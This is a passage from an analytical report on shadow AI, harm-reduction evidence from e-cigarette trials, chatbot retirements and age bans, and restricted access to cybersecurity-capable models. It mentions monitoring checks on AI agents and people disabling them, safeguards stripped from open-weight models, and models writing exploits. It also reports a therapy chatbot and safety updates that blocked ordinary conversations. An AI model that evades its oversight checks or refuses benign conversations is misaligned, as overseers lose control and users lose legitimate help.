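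Aona's case study *How an Australian healthcare organisation cut Shadow AI prompts by 92.8%* describes an anonymous customer whose staff had sent 446 prompts outside the approved tool. The organisation blocked unwanted platforms and added warnings or checks before people could submit a prompt. Thirty days later, the count was 32. Aona sells the software that counted the prompts, and it chose which customer to write about. The study had no comparison group and didn't count prompts sent from phones.

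Even taken at face value, this is evidence for controls rather than for supplying a tool. The organisation already had an approved tool when staff sent the 446 prompts, so having one had not been enough. But the controls may have worked only because staff had an approved tool to switch to. A second site with the same controls and no approved tool would have tested this.

Mount Sinai, a hospital group in New York, relies on providing approved tools rather than on penalties. It is expanding access to Copilot and Gemini through staff's normal work login, according to TechTarget's *Mitigating shadow AI use among clinicians as demand grows*. It also holds town halls and runs a "digital concierge" that answers questions. Girish Nadkarni, its chief AI officer, said the aim was to make it easier for staff to use the secure tools than to pay for their own. This approach removes several of the obstacles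 in the choice model, but the article includes no figures on shadow AI use before or after these changes.

Better approved tools might win over some of the healthcare workers who use unauthorised AI. In a survey of more than 500 American healthcare workers, Wolters Kluwer (2026), which sells information and software to hospitals, found that 17% had used unauthorised AI at work. Among the care providers who had done so, 24% said their main reason was that it worked better than the approved tools, and 45% wanted a faster workflow. The first group would presumably switch if the approved tool caught up. Many in the second might too, but some may have had no approved tool, and others may have had one that was slow to access. The survey covered people's reasons, but not what they would do next.

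### Conditions for success, and the exceptions

NIPRGPT and GenAI.mil both offered commercial models or versions of them, so the capability gap with public chatbots was small. Staff could easily use both from their work computers without paying. Both also accepted sensitive files that staff could not lawfully give to a public chatbot, which gave the approved tools an advantage of their own. Mount Sinai's approach also offers commercial models, or versions of them, and free access from work computers.

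The pattern is uncertain because use of these tools was measured differently and at different times. NIPRGPT's 700,000 users, between a fifth and a quarter of the department's staff, were counted over 18 months. Argo's share was under 10%, but that is a monthly figure, so NIPRGPT may have done no better. GenAI.mil clearly did better, with 17% of personnel using it nearly every day, but that was two years later, when AI had improved and was far more widely used.

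A department-wide order and a lack of approved rivals look essential at GenAI.mil, and NIPRGPT had neither. But orders and restrictions seem better at getting people to open a tool than at making them prefer it. Amazon steered engineers towards Kiro, for example, but they pressed for Claude Code and got it.

Supplying well-known products doesn't reliably end shadow AI either. TechTarget's *With shadow AI, sometimes the cure is worse than the disease* describes research in which 79% of organisations officially provided AI services such as ChatGPT, Copilot or Gemini, yet 53% of corporate knowledge workers admitted to using unsanctioned tools. Despite efforts to monitor and block such use, 44% of users said that they or their colleagues put confidential data into these tools. The 44% is a poor measure of how many people do this, because one careless employee can lead a whole team to answer yes.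 The 53% is harder to dismiss. Even if every worker at the 21% of organisations without an official service used unsanctioned tools, about 40% of workers at the other organisations must have used them too, assuming that both groups have similar numbers of workers per organisation.

An employer can also lose the conditions that made its tool successful. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, warned in September that the department doesn't have enough computing capacity, and wanted to cut costs by matching model size to the task, according to Harper. A smaller model would be enough for job descriptions and routine emails. If the department also moves harder work onto smaller models, the half million people who use AI nearly every day will be the first to notice any drop in quality.

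## Safer consumer products and the evidence on harm reduction

The Pentagon could order its staff to log in to an approved platform, but a company that sells a safer chatbot to the public can't make people use it, and its customers can quickly switch to a riskier product. Health services have long had the same problem with smokers. One answer is harm reduction, which means offering people a less dangerous way to do a risky activity without requiring them to stop. The best measurements come from nicotine, because researchers have compared substitutes for cigarettes in randomised trials.

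### E-cigarettes against patches and gum

An e-cigarette heats a liquid, which usually contains nicotine, into a vapour that the user inhales. Because nothing burns, the user takes in much less of the chemicals that make smoking deadly.

*A Randomized Trial of E-Cigarettes versus Nicotine-Replacement Therapy* (Hajek, Phillips-Waller and Przulj, 2019) reports the kind of comparison that is missing for approved AI tools. Between 2015 and 2018, the researchers recruited 886 smokers through English stop-smoking services and randomly assigned them to two groups. One group chose from patches, gum, sprays and other nicotine-replacement products, free for up to three months, and 88% combined several. The other group received a refillable e-cigarette and one bottle of liquid, and had to buy further supplies themselves. Both groups had weekly support sessions for at least four weeks.

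A year later, 18.0% of the e-cigarette group had stopped smoking, compared with 9.9% of the nicotine-replacement group. Participants counted as having quit only if they had smoked no more than five cigarettes since two weeks after their quit date and passed a breath test. Dropouts counted as smokers. The participants knew which product they had, so some of those with patches may have made less effort. The researchers tried to limit this by admitting only people with no strong preference for either product.

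The e-cigarettes nearly doubled the success rate, but 82% of the people who received one did not stop smoking for the year, even though all of them had asked for help with quitting.

After a year, 80% of the people in the e-cigarette group who had stopped smoking were still vaping, while only 9% of those who had stopped in the other group were still using nicotine replacement. Patches and gum did better at getting people off both cigarettes and substitutes, with about 7% of that group managing it, compared with under 4% of the e-cigarette group. The value of the e-cigarette result therefore depends on how harmful years of vaping turn out to be.

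Other trials have had similar results. Cochrane, a network of medical reviewers, updated its review *Can electronic cigarettes help people stop smoking* in August 2026 and now covers 80 studies with 29,861 smokers. The review estimates that 8 to 10 of every 100 people who try to quit with nicotine e-cigarettes stop smoking for at least six months, compared with six on nicotine replacement and five with counselling alone or no help. A pharmacist quoted in The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Vapes more effective than other smoking cessation methods, Cochrane review finds* (2026) objects that the trials used many kinds of nicotine replacement, so they don't prove that vaping beats the best combination of a patch and a faster-acting product. The English trial partly answers this objection, because most of its comparison group combined products and had expert help.

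The advantage can disappear outside trials. *Role of e-cigarettes and pharmacotherapy during attempts to quit cigarette smoking* followed 2,443 American daily smokers who tried to quit between 2013 and 2016. About 10% stopped for a year or more, whether they used e-cigarettes, medicines or nothing. The study matched similar smokers, but those who chose an aid may still have been more addicted in ways the data didn't capture. Most people who buy an e-cigarette in a shop also don't get weekly support. An AI company that simply puts a safer product on sale should probably expect results closer to these than to the trial's.

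### What a substitute has to resemble

Hajek, Przulj and colleagues (2026), in *Continuing use of e‐cigarettes after stopping smoking and relapse*, think e-cigarettes work better than patches most likely because they are closer to cigarettes in how they deliver nicotine and how they feel to use. The trial's results fit this explanation. Participants found e-cigarettes less satisfying than cigarettes but more satisfying than nicotine replacement, and those who had quit with e-cigarettes had weaker urges to smoke. Over the first four weeks, 53% of the e-cigarette group used their product every day, compared with 10% of the nicotine replacement group.

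A substitute that people keep using may also protect them from relapse for longer. Among participants who weren't smoking at six months, 38% of the e-cigarette group had relapsed by the end of the year, compared with 52% of the nicotine-replacement group. Hajek and colleagues consider this a sign of cause and effect because participants were randomly assigned to a product. But this comparison includes only people who had quit, and they weren't a random subset of each group, so it is weaker evidence than the main result.

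Part of the appeal of e-cigarettes may be the ritual. In *The Effect of 12-Week e-Cigarette Use on Smoking Abstinence at 1 Year*, 20% of smokers given nicotine-free e-cigarettes hadn't smoked in the week before the one-year check, compared with 24% of those given nicotine e-cigarettes and 10% of those given counselling alone. However, under 4% of any group had stayed off cigarettes throughout, and Cochrane estimates that six in 100 people quit with nicotine-free e-cigarettes, versus five in 100 with counselling or no support.

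A safer substitute needn't copy every feature of the product it replaces. The trial in England supplied tobacco-flavoured liquid, but Pesola, Myers Smith and colleagues (2025) report in *Patterns of e-Cigarette Use and Smoking Cessation Outcomes* that about half the vapers had moved to other flavours within four weeks. Of those still vaping after a year, 37% of the people who had changed flavour had quit smoking, compared with 20% of those who had kept to tobacco flavour. But people who were doing well may just have been keener to try other flavours.

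For AI, the equivalent is to keep what attracts people and remove what harms them. A cigarette's appeal comes largely from nicotine and its harm mostly from smoke, so an e-cigarette can provide the nicotine without most of the harm. A managed ChatGPT account likewise keeps the answers and reduces the risk to data. This is much harder when the danger is that a chatbot flatters people or makes them dependent on it, because the warmth that attracts them may also be what harms them, and a developer who removes it will attract fewer users.

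### When a safer product increases harm

A safer product also causes some harm, because some people use it on top of what they already use, and others would otherwise have used neither. A simple formula shows how this harm can add up.

Suppose N people use the unsafe product. When the safer one appears, a share d of them switches completely, and a share b becomes mixed users who keep a fraction k of their old use. Another nN people start using the safer product without having used the old one. If r_u is the harm per user of the unsafe product and r_s that of the safer one, then

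Change in harm = −dN(r_u − r_s) − bN[(1 − k)r_u − r_s] + nN·r_s

A negative result means that harm falls. Each person who switches completely reduces harm by the difference between the two products' harms. People who use both products avoid only the harm from the use they gave up and take on the harm of the safer product, and new users can only add harm.

The following example uses invented numbers. An unsafe product has 1,000 users, with a harm of 1 each. A fifth of them switch completely to a safer one, two fifths use both and keep 80% of their old use, and 500 new users arrive.

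| Group | People | Change in harm if r_s = 0.1 | Change in harm if r_s = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch completely | 200 | −180 | −100 |
| Use both products | 400 | −40 | +120 |
| Keep only the unsafe product | 400 | 0 | 0 |
| New users | 500 | +50 | +250 |
| Total | | −170 | +270 |

People make the same choices in both columns. Either way, the offer removes as much unsafe use as 280 people would account for, made up of the 200 who switched and a fifth of the use of the other 400. But 1,100 people now use the safer product. Harm therefore falls only if r_s is below 280/1,100, or about a quarter of r_u. In general, the two effects cancel out when

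r_s/r_u = [d + b(1 − k)]/(d + b + n)

Much of the change of sign comes from the mixed users, who each give up a fifth of the old harm and so end up worse off if the safer product is more than a fifth as harmful as the old one. New users also contribute. If a clinic gives the product only to people who already smoke, n is zero, and even a product 46% as harmful as cigarettes would reduce harm in this example. At work, n includes colleagues who start using AI because of the approved tool.

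The formula leaves out what new users do next. If a tenth of the 500 also take up the unsafe product, that adds 50, and the reduction of 170 shrinks to 120. But some new users would have started on the unsafe product if the safer one hadn't existed, and for them the safer product prevents harm.

Nicotine researchers disagree about people who both smoke and vape. Pesola and colleagues studied participants in the English trial who were still smoking a week after their quit date. By the fourth week, 24% of those who also vaped had stopped smoking, compared with 5% of those who only smoked. After a year, breath tests confirmed that 19% of participants who used both at four weeks had cut their smoking by at least half, compared with 8% of those who only smoked at that point. Using both may therefore be a stage on the way to switching, though people who were trying harder to quit were probably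 also more likely to keep vaping.

*Vaping cessation interventions* cites a 2024 analysis of 107 studies in which people who both smoked and vaped had higher risks of asthma, stroke and other conditions than people who only smoked. Heavy smokers and people who already feel ill may be more likely to try vaping, so vaping may not be the cause of the higher risks. But many people who do both still seem to keep up most of their smoking. In *Trends and patterns of dual use of combustible tobacco and e‐cigarettes*, which covers England from 2016 to 2024, 77% to 84% of cigarette smokers who also vaped smoked daily, depending on the type of cigarette.

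E-cigarettes can help adults but harm teenagers. More than two thirds of American teenagers who try any tobacco product start with e-cigarettes, according to *Vaping cessation interventions*. Some of them would otherwise have started with cigarettes, but the rest started because of the safer product.

### Therapy apps that closed

Woebot, a cautious therapy chatbot, disappeared while general chatbots remained. It launched in 2017 and guided people through conversations based on cognitive behavioural therapy. In April 2025 its maker announced that it would retire the app on 30 June, according to HLTH's *Woebot Health Is Shutting Down Its App* (2025).

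The founder, Alison Darcy, blamed the cost and difficulty of getting marketing authorisation from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), as Aguilar reported in *What a therapy bot shutdown says about AI regulation* (2025). The FDA had also given developers no guidance on testing products based on large language models. A general chatbot not marketed as a treatment can mostly avoid these requirements, even if people use it for the same problems.

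Woebot's caution could also put users off. A woman with obsessive-compulsive disorder told the broadcaster KQED that when she typed the word "suicide" to describe a fear rather than a wish, the chatbot treated her as being in crisis. Darcy replied that Woebot was not intended for people with this disorder or as a crisis service. Someone who keeps getting crisis advice they don't need has a reason to try a chatbot that can understand what they mean, whether or not it is safer.

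Neither HLTH nor Aguilar reports where Woebot's users went. Many people were already taking mental health problems to general chatbots. Behavioral Health Business' *AI Mental Health App Shuts Down, Citing Safety Concerns* (2025) reports that about 13% of people aged 12 to 21 have asked generative AI for mental health advice. Most of them had probably never used a therapy app, so the figure is little evidence of what Woebot's closure changed.

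Another therapy app, Yara AI, closed later that year because its co-founder, Joe Braidwood, concluded that AI is dangerous for people in crisis. Fortune (2025) reported that the app had only "low thousands" of users, while many of the people it hoped to reach relied on general chatbots.

Closing an app removes its harm but adds the harm of whatever its users choose next. If a share m of them moves to a product with harm r_u, closing an app with harm r_s reduces total harm only if m × r_u is smaller than r_s. If Yara was half as dangerous as a general chatbot, closing it reduced harm only if fewer than half of its users moved to one. Braidwood doubted that any such app was safe for people in crisis. If Yara was no safer for them than a general chatbot, closing it did not increase harm even if all of them moved to one. The calculation ignores any good that Yara did for its other users.

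### OpenAI replaces GPT-4o

OpenAI could do more than a company with a rival product, because it could replace the model inside an app people already used. On 7 August 2025 it made GPT-5 the default in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o, which some users regarded as a friend. According to Wu's *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026), the company listed a reduction in "unhealthy levels of emotional reliance" among GPT-5's improvements. Users protested under the hashtag #keep4o, and within days OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying customers.

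In September OpenAI confirmed that ChatGPT could switch sensitive or emotional conversations to a different model partway through, whichever model the user had chosen. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) reports that in October the company promised a version with a personality closer to what people had liked about GPT-4o. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, this time with about two weeks' notice.

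Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, analysed 1,482 English-language posts from the first nine days of the protest. About 27% expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and about 13% described depending on it for work or other practical tasks. Many users also resented losing the choice. The posts came from only 381 accounts, all using the protest's own hashtag, so they help explain the anger but can't show what share of ChatGPT's users felt it.

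The smokers in the English trial had asked for help because they wanted to stop, whereas the people who fought to keep GPT-4o mostly saw no reason to stop. A voluntary substitute would probably have won over few of them. Even with cigarettes, people often doubt that the safer product is safer. In a July 2026 survey reported by The Pharmaceutical Journal, 54% of adults believed that vaping was at least as harmful as smoking.

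Users called the newer models cold, but *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) tested several GPT generations and found no change in measured empathy, only in how the models handled safety. Users may have experienced caution as coldness. They may also have missed something an empathy score doesn't capture. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* mentions complaints that GPT-5 had forgotten the rapport users had with GPT-4o and couldn't follow the private language they had developed.

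Moving only sensitive conversations to another model is a milder step than removing the original model, because it doesn't affect ordinary chats, but attached users care most about the sensitive ones. *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (2026), a study of Reddit posts, includes complaints that ChatGPT ignored the user's choice of model and that safety updates blocked conversations people had been having safely for months.

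ChatGPT's own records could make such a measure look better than it is. Suppose users have 100 sensitive conversations with GPT-4o, each with a harm of 1, and OpenAI moves 90 of them to a model that is half as harmful. If everybody stays, harm falls from 100 to 55. If users instead take 30 of those 90 conversations to an app twice as harmful as GPT-4o, total harm stays at 100, but harm inside ChatGPT falls to 40. OpenAI would therefore see a bigger improvement than if nobody had left.

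None of these studies tracks how many people left ChatGPT or what they used instead. In one post that Lai reproduces, a user suggests it may be time to get used to Gemini, which isn't obviously more dangerous. Others may have looked for GPT-4o itself. Wu notes that OpenAI still offered developers a November 2024 version after the retirement, so people could have reached it through other software, presumably without ChatGPT's model switching.

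### The cost of the change itself

A forced switch can hurt people even if the new product is safer. In *Disrupted Companionship*, Do, Yuan and colleagues (2026) compiled 30 cases between February 2023 and May 2026 in which a company changed, restricted or closed an AI that people used for companionship. Safety or regulation was a reason in half of them. For 19 cases, they analysed about 7.1 million Reddit posts and comments from 90 days before the change to 14 days after. Expressions of anxiety, stress, grief and suicidal thoughts increased immediately after the change. Several of these effects were larger when the change interrupted the relationship more severely or the company did less to help users through it.

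This doesn't prove that individual users got worse. A controversial change brings upset people to a forum, so the average post can express more distress even if nobody's state of mind has changed. The cases also lean towards upsetting changes, because any change short of losing the companion altogether was included only if it had provoked a documented negative reaction. And two weeks is too short to show whether people recovered. Still, an increase in suicidal expression is a good reason for companies to plan such changes carefully.

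The net-harm formula leaves out these harms, which is reasonable when people switch by choice, but a company that takes a product away should include them. Giving notice may reduce them. In an experiment that Do and colleagues cite, people warned before an AI interaction ended felt less loss than those who weren't.

Advance notice also gives people time to rebuild what they are losing. Do and colleagues describe Banks's study of 58 users of Soulmate, a companion app that shut down. Many compared the loss to a death, and users often tried to recreate their companion on another platform. The study provides better evidence of where users went than any of the GPT-4o studies, but it doesn't show whether the new platforms were safer.

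### Character.AI shuts out minors

Character.AI lets people chat with characters that other users have created. After a 14-year-old user's suicide, the company came under heavy legal and regulatory pressure. In October 2025 it announced that it would end open-ended chat for under-18s, first limiting them to two hours a day and then removing their access in late November. It had previously tried a teenage version that restricted romantic and other mature conversations.

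Some users would have preferred limits of that kind. In *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (2026), a study of teenagers' overreliance on companion chatbots, one user says many teenagers use the chatbots for comfort, for creativity and to get through hard moments. Another recommends sensible limits for younger users and a block on sexual material. But a third describes a chatbot that kept using sexual language after the user said they were underage. If filters fail like that, a company has a stronger case for removing access altogether.

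A ban works only if the company knows who is under 18. *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026) reports that Character.AI enforced its age limits weakly, that people could easily sign up with a false age, and that anecdotal evidence suggested young people still got in. This account appears to date from before the November ban, so the checks may have improved since.

A teenager who gets in with a false age may also lose the protections of the teenage version. Suppose 1,000 teenagers each suffer 0.4 units of harm on the restricted version, and would each suffer 1 unit on the adult version or a rival app. By the same rule as for Yara, the ban reduces total harm only if fewer than 400 of them carry on elsewhere or under a false age. If 300 do, total harm falls from 400 to 300, but if 500 do, it rises to 500, even though half of the teenagers have stopped completely.

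Some Character.AI users look for alternatives. *Caught in a Mafia Romance* (2026), a study of Reddit discussions about the platform, has a category that includes posts about moving to other services and about tools users built to help each other move. Such tools make leaving easier because people don't have to start over. But the category doesn't show how many people look for alternatives, and the discussions aren't limited to teenagers.

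Character.AI can count the teenage accounts that become inactive, but it can't tell whether their owners stopped using companion apps, lied about their age or moved to another app. Researchers could find out by recording which apps a panel of young people open, with the participants' consent and their parents' where needed. They would have to start before the company announces a ban on under-18s, and include 18- and 19-year-olds, who keep their access, as a comparison group. If the use of rival companion apps then rose among 16- and 17-year-olds but not among the older group, the ban probably caused the increase.

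## What this means for safety rules that restrict deployment

Character.AI's ban on under-18s is an example of restricted deployment, which means making an AI system available only to some users, in some places or for some purposes to limit risk. AI companies now similarly restrict access to the models that are best at finding security flaws, and governments sometimes order them to. People who are shut out may use something else instead, so these rules can fail for the same reason an approved chatbot can. How much that matters depends on the rule's purpose.

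### Who can use the strongest models

In April 2026 Anthropic gave about 50 organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, which is unusually good at finding security flaws. It then expanded this programme, Project Glasswing, to about 200 (Tolomia, 2026, *Anthropic is expanding its restricted cybersecurity AI program to roughly 200 partners*). In a staged release like this, a company starts with a small group and admits more people as its safeguards improve. When it expanded the programme, Anthropic wrote that, as far as it knew, no developer yet had safeguards strong enough for a general release. But on 9 June it announced a public version, Fable 5, which blocks cybersecurity work that could help attackers as well as defenders.

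On 12 June the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 and to Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, over national security risks. Two weeks later it let more than 100 trusted American organisations use Mythos 5, according to The News International's *US approves Anthropic's Mythos AI for over 100 organizations* (2026). Fable 5 was still restricted at that point, according to Constantin's *US clears Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 access for trusted cyber defenders* (2026). So for a while the public couldn't use Fable 5, even though approved defenders could use Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards. By September the public had Fable 5.1.

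The current pair, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, are the same underlying model with different safeguards, according to the software directory TrustList's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. To use Mythos directly for security work, people have to pass one of three levels of vetting, described in Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026):

| Level | Permitted work | Who can apply | Approved users | Target for a decision |
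|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Analysing malware, responding to incidents, confirming flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorised attack tests, developing exploits | Organisations | Up to 75 | Two weeks, currently longer |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attack tests on critical systems such as power grids | Organisations | Up to 25 | None |

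Individuals have to show government identification, while organisations that want Red Team Access also have to confirm that they run background checks and control the devices their testers use. Anthropic reviews every application for Specialized Access with the US government.

OpenAI's Daybreak programme has two levels. Daybreak Blue gives approved defenders OpenAI's general models with fewer safeguards, and Daybreak Red gives them models trained for security research. The newest of these, GPT-6 Cyber, went first to a few selected Red customers on 5 November, and the rest were due to get it within weeks, according to *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm* (Shao, 2026). Google offers vetted defenders its Gemini 4 Argon model without cybersecurity safeguards.

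A company can also give people a model's output without giving them direct access to the model. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes a scanner that runs Mythos 5 in the background and returns a list of flaws with suggested repairs. Customers can't ask it to write an exploit.

Country blocks and employer bans are much blunter, because they apply to everyone in a country or company and often offer nothing in exchange.

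### Confidential data, catastrophic misuse and unsupervised agents

Rules that restrict AI systems usually have one of three aims, and the value of a partial success can vary greatly depending on the aim.

If a rule aims to protect data, its success depends on the total amount of unsafe use. One that keeps 90% of confidential documents out of personal accounts avoids most of the harm, unless the other 10% are the most sensitive.

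To prevent a catastrophe, such as an attack on a power grid, a rule needs to keep capable models away from even a few determined people. Suppose there are 20 such people, and each has a 10% chance of getting a model despite the rule. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. Cutting each person's chance to 1% reduces this to about 18%. So a rule that stops 90% of people would be a success for data protection but nearly useless for preventing a catastrophe. This calculation assumes that the 20 act independently, and getting a model isn't the same as carrying out an attack. It also leaves out any benefit from delaying people who eventually get a model.

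The share of agents' work that runs under safeguards matters most for keeping them supervised. In Anthropic's experiment, an automatic check blocked 89% of dangerous commands. If 90% of an organisation's agent work goes through a check like that, it stops about 80% of dangerous commands, compared with about 53% if only 60% of the work does. These figures are too optimistic if people turn the check off for their riskiest tasks. The number of dangerous commands that get through also grows with the amount of agent work, even if the share under safeguards stays the same.

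Vetting users doesn't stop them from letting an agent run unsupervised. OpenAI requires individual Daybreak users to have hardware security keys, but only "strongly" encourages customers to switch its coding agent from full access to automatic review (*Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows*, 2026). OpenAI could easily make automatic review a condition of access too, at least for agents that can reach live systems.

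The research on shadow AI is strong evidence about data protection because it covers the people who leak the data. An accountant who uses a personal chatbot to save ten minutes is a typical case, so a survey of accountants is informative even if it has other faults.

The evidence from office workers is much weaker when applied to catastrophic misuse. If one worker in 100,000 wanted to use AI for a serious attack, Gartner's survey of 12,004 people would have had only about an 11% chance of including even one of them. Such people also have different motives. In the choice model, three extra minutes of effort can decide which tool an office worker uses, but someone planning a crime for months will hardly notice them. The comparison can also overstate how easily attackers would get around restrictions. Office workers leave approved tools so easily because a good alternative is already on their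 phones, whereas an attacker who fails Anthropic's vetting can't simply open a personal Mythos account.

### Italy's month without ChatGPT

On 1 April 2023 Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns, and lifted the block late that month after OpenAI responded to them. Because the block was sudden and neighbouring countries had none, economists could use those countries as a comparison group. The data on approved workplace tools mostly lack such a group.

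In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) tracked more than 8,000 GitHub users and compared changes in activity in Italy with those in Austria and France. In the first two working days after Italy's ChatGPT ban, Italian developers who listed an employer or other organisation were about half as likely as before to release a new version of their software. Their release rate then recovered.

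The 50% fall amounts to only 1.2 percentage points, because a developer had only about a 2.4% chance of releasing anything on a given day. Kreitmeir and Raschky looked at four measures of activity, each for developers with and without an organisation. Of the eight results for those two days, only this one was statistically significant. With that many comparisons, one such result could easily be due to chance.

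Kreitmeir and Raschky later replaced the paper with a larger study, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), which came to a different conclusion. It covered over 36,000 users, added Spain to the comparison and used four working days on either side of the ban. The overall output of experienced developers didn't change systematically, though they did slightly less routine work such as fixing bugs. Less experienced developers became about 10% more likely to produce something on the first two working days of the ban. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that faulty answers from ChatGPT had been slowing beginners down. That was plausible in early 2023, but we can infer little from it about current models.

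The 2023 paper found that Italy's ChatGPT ban was followed by a significant increase in the use of tools that get around internet blocks, compared with other EU countries. It measured this with daily Google searches and data from one such tool. The 2024 version calls the evidence "tentative". Both versions describe Italian internet users in general, so neither shows how many ChatGPT users kept using it or how many waited for the ban to end.

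*Beyond Code* (2025), another study of the Italian ban, points out that circumvention also makes a ban look less disruptive than it was for those who obeyed it. If losing ChatGPT reduces a developer's output by 10%, but 30% of developers keep using it, average output falls by only 7%. The unchanged output of experienced developers could therefore mean that they didn't need ChatGPT, that they kept using it, or that they switched to another tool. GitHub's coding assistant and several rival chatbots stayed available throughout the ban.

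None of this measures whether the ban protected anyone's data. If Italians switched to another chatbot, they may have given the same details to a different company. OpenAI did respond to the ban within weeks, and a regulator may achieve more by changing the supplier's behaviour this way than by changing what users do.

### Age checks and the sites that ignore them

Laws in many American states that require pornography websites to check that visitors are adults give an idea of what happens when only some suppliers follow a rule. Lang and colleagues, in *Do Age-Verification Bills Change Search Behavior?*, compared Google searches in states that adopted such laws with a weighted combination of states that had not. Searches for the largest site that complied fell by about 51%. Searches for a large site that didn't comply rose by about 48%, and searches for tools that hide a user's location rose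 by about 24%.

The first two percentages have different bases, so they may not nearly cancel out. Suppose people had searched for the compliant site 100 times, and it then lost 51 of those searches. If they had searched for the other site just as often, its gain would be 48 searches, almost as many as the compliant site lost. If they had searched for it only 30 times, the gain would be about 14. Searches also aren't the same as visits, since regular visitors may go straight to a site. Nor can the data distinguish an adult who dislikes uploading identification from a 15-year-old who can't pass the check, although the laws were meant to stop only the 15-year-old.

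Even so, this is good evidence that a rule can send many people to suppliers that ignore it. It probably applies best to consumer chatbots, where a user can find a similar product in a minute. It applies less well to the strongest cybersecurity models, because so far no supplier offers an equally good one without restrictions.

### How much time a restriction buys

The likeliest unrestricted rival is an open-weight model. Once its developer has published the weights, people can remove the safeguards, and nobody can monitor every copy or withdraw the model. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) therefore regards the gap between closed and open-weight models as preparation time for defenders, in AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*

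*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures this gap in days. For each open-weight model, it counts the days since a publicly available closed model first scored as high on a broad index of ability. The best open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 64 days behind when its developer released the weights on 4 November. By 3 December it was 93 days behind, because the gap grows by a day every day until a better open-weight model comes out. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

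The gap seems to be longer in cybersecurity. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* put it at six to seven months in October, using Epoch AI's index of cybersecurity ability.

| What the tests cover | Best open-weight models lag by | Source |
|---|---|---|
| General ability, December 2026 | About 3 months | Raschka |
| General ability, January to May 2026 | 4 months on average | Epoch AI |
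| Cybersecurity, mid-2026 | 4 to 7 months | AISI |
| Cybersecurity, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months | Barry |

Kimi K3.1 Pro came out after Barry's estimate, so the gap in cybersecurity may have narrowed since. AISI had measured a gap of 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025, which also suggests the gap is shrinking. But Raschka's figures show no steady trend. Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind at its release, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 and Kimi K3 was 95.

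Benchmarks may make open-weight models look closer to closed models than they are. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 benchmarks and found a gap of four to six months on those with public questions, but eight to ten months on those with private ones. One likely reason is that some developers train their models, deliberately or not, on material that resembles the public questions. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) considered GLM-5.2, which was probably the best open-weight model for cybersecurity at its release, "significantly less capable" than the strongest closed American models.

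All of these gaps are measured from when a closed model becomes public or its developer announces it, but vetted defenders can get access earlier. Fable 5 came out on 9 June, and by Raschka's figures an open-weight model had passed its general score by 4 November, at most 148 days later. Glasswing's first partners had been using Mythos Preview since April. If Mythos Preview was about as capable as Fable 5, they had up to two months more than the public figures suggest. A staged release therefore gives defenders more time by letting them start earlier, but it can't control when open-weight models catch up.

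Someone who wants to run a model on an ordinary computer has to wait longer. In August 2025, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reported that models small enough for consumer hardware took a year or less to match the best AI. That delay might hold back a curious teenager, but a well-funded criminal group can rent bigger machines.

### What defenders can do in three months or six

For defenders, repairing software flaws is now harder than finding them, and it takes longer. Glasswing's partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in roughly two months. OpenAI's researchers used GPT-6 Cyber to write working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core software of many servers, and 588 of those flaws were previously unknown.

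One rough indication of how fast repairs can go comes from CyberScoop, which reported that Anthropic's scanner, then using a weaker public model, had helped customers patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, or about 700 a week. If defenders started with 10,000 known flaws and kept up that pace, they would patch about 9,100 in three months (13 weeks) and all of them well within six and a half months (28 weeks).

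| New flaws found per week | Unpatched after 13 weeks | Unpatched after 28 weeks |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 900 | 0 |
| 400 | 6,100 | 1,600 |
| 700 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 1,250 | 17,150 | 25,400 |

If defenders find no more flaws, they nearly finish in three months, and with six they have about three months to spare. If they find 400 a week, the extra time makes a big difference. The last row uses the rate at which Glasswing's partners found flaws. At that rate, even six months isn't enough because the list grows faster than defenders can shorten it, so more time helps only if they can also patch faster. The list grows because defenders are finding flaws that already existed, not because software is getting worse. The two rates come from different groups of organisations, and 700 a week is for one product in its first weeks, so the table shows how the numbers interact rather than what will happen.

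Users remain exposed until they install a repair, and a published repair shows attackers where the flaw was. Epoch AI found in October that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working exploits before users had received the update. It did this for six releases, for about $1,000 each. If a defender publishes a fix in the second month and ships it in the fourth, attackers have two months in which they don't need a Mythos-class model to exploit the flaw.

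In three months, a hospital could install the updates its suppliers have already released, starting with internet-facing systems, and disconnect old equipment that nobody can repair. It probably couldn't test every update on its medical devices or replace an outdated patient record system. Six or seven months would allow more of that testing, but replacing the record system would take longer. Defenders should therefore start with the flaws that an attacker could use to do the most damage with a slightly weaker model, since attackers will get that kind of model soonest.

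Vetting uses up some of this time. An organisation that waits four weeks for Red Team Access loses about 30% of a 13-week head start, but only 14% of a 28-week one. The people who most need the time may also be the slowest to apply. In a joint report cited by CyberScoop, three security organisations warn that defenders are "likely to be overwhelmed" in the near term because attackers with AI can exploit flaws faster than defenders can patch them.

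If open-weight models stay six months behind the leading models, defenders get six months with each new level of ability before attackers have it. But a defender who doesn't finish preparing for one level in that time starts the next with a backlog.

### The alignment tax

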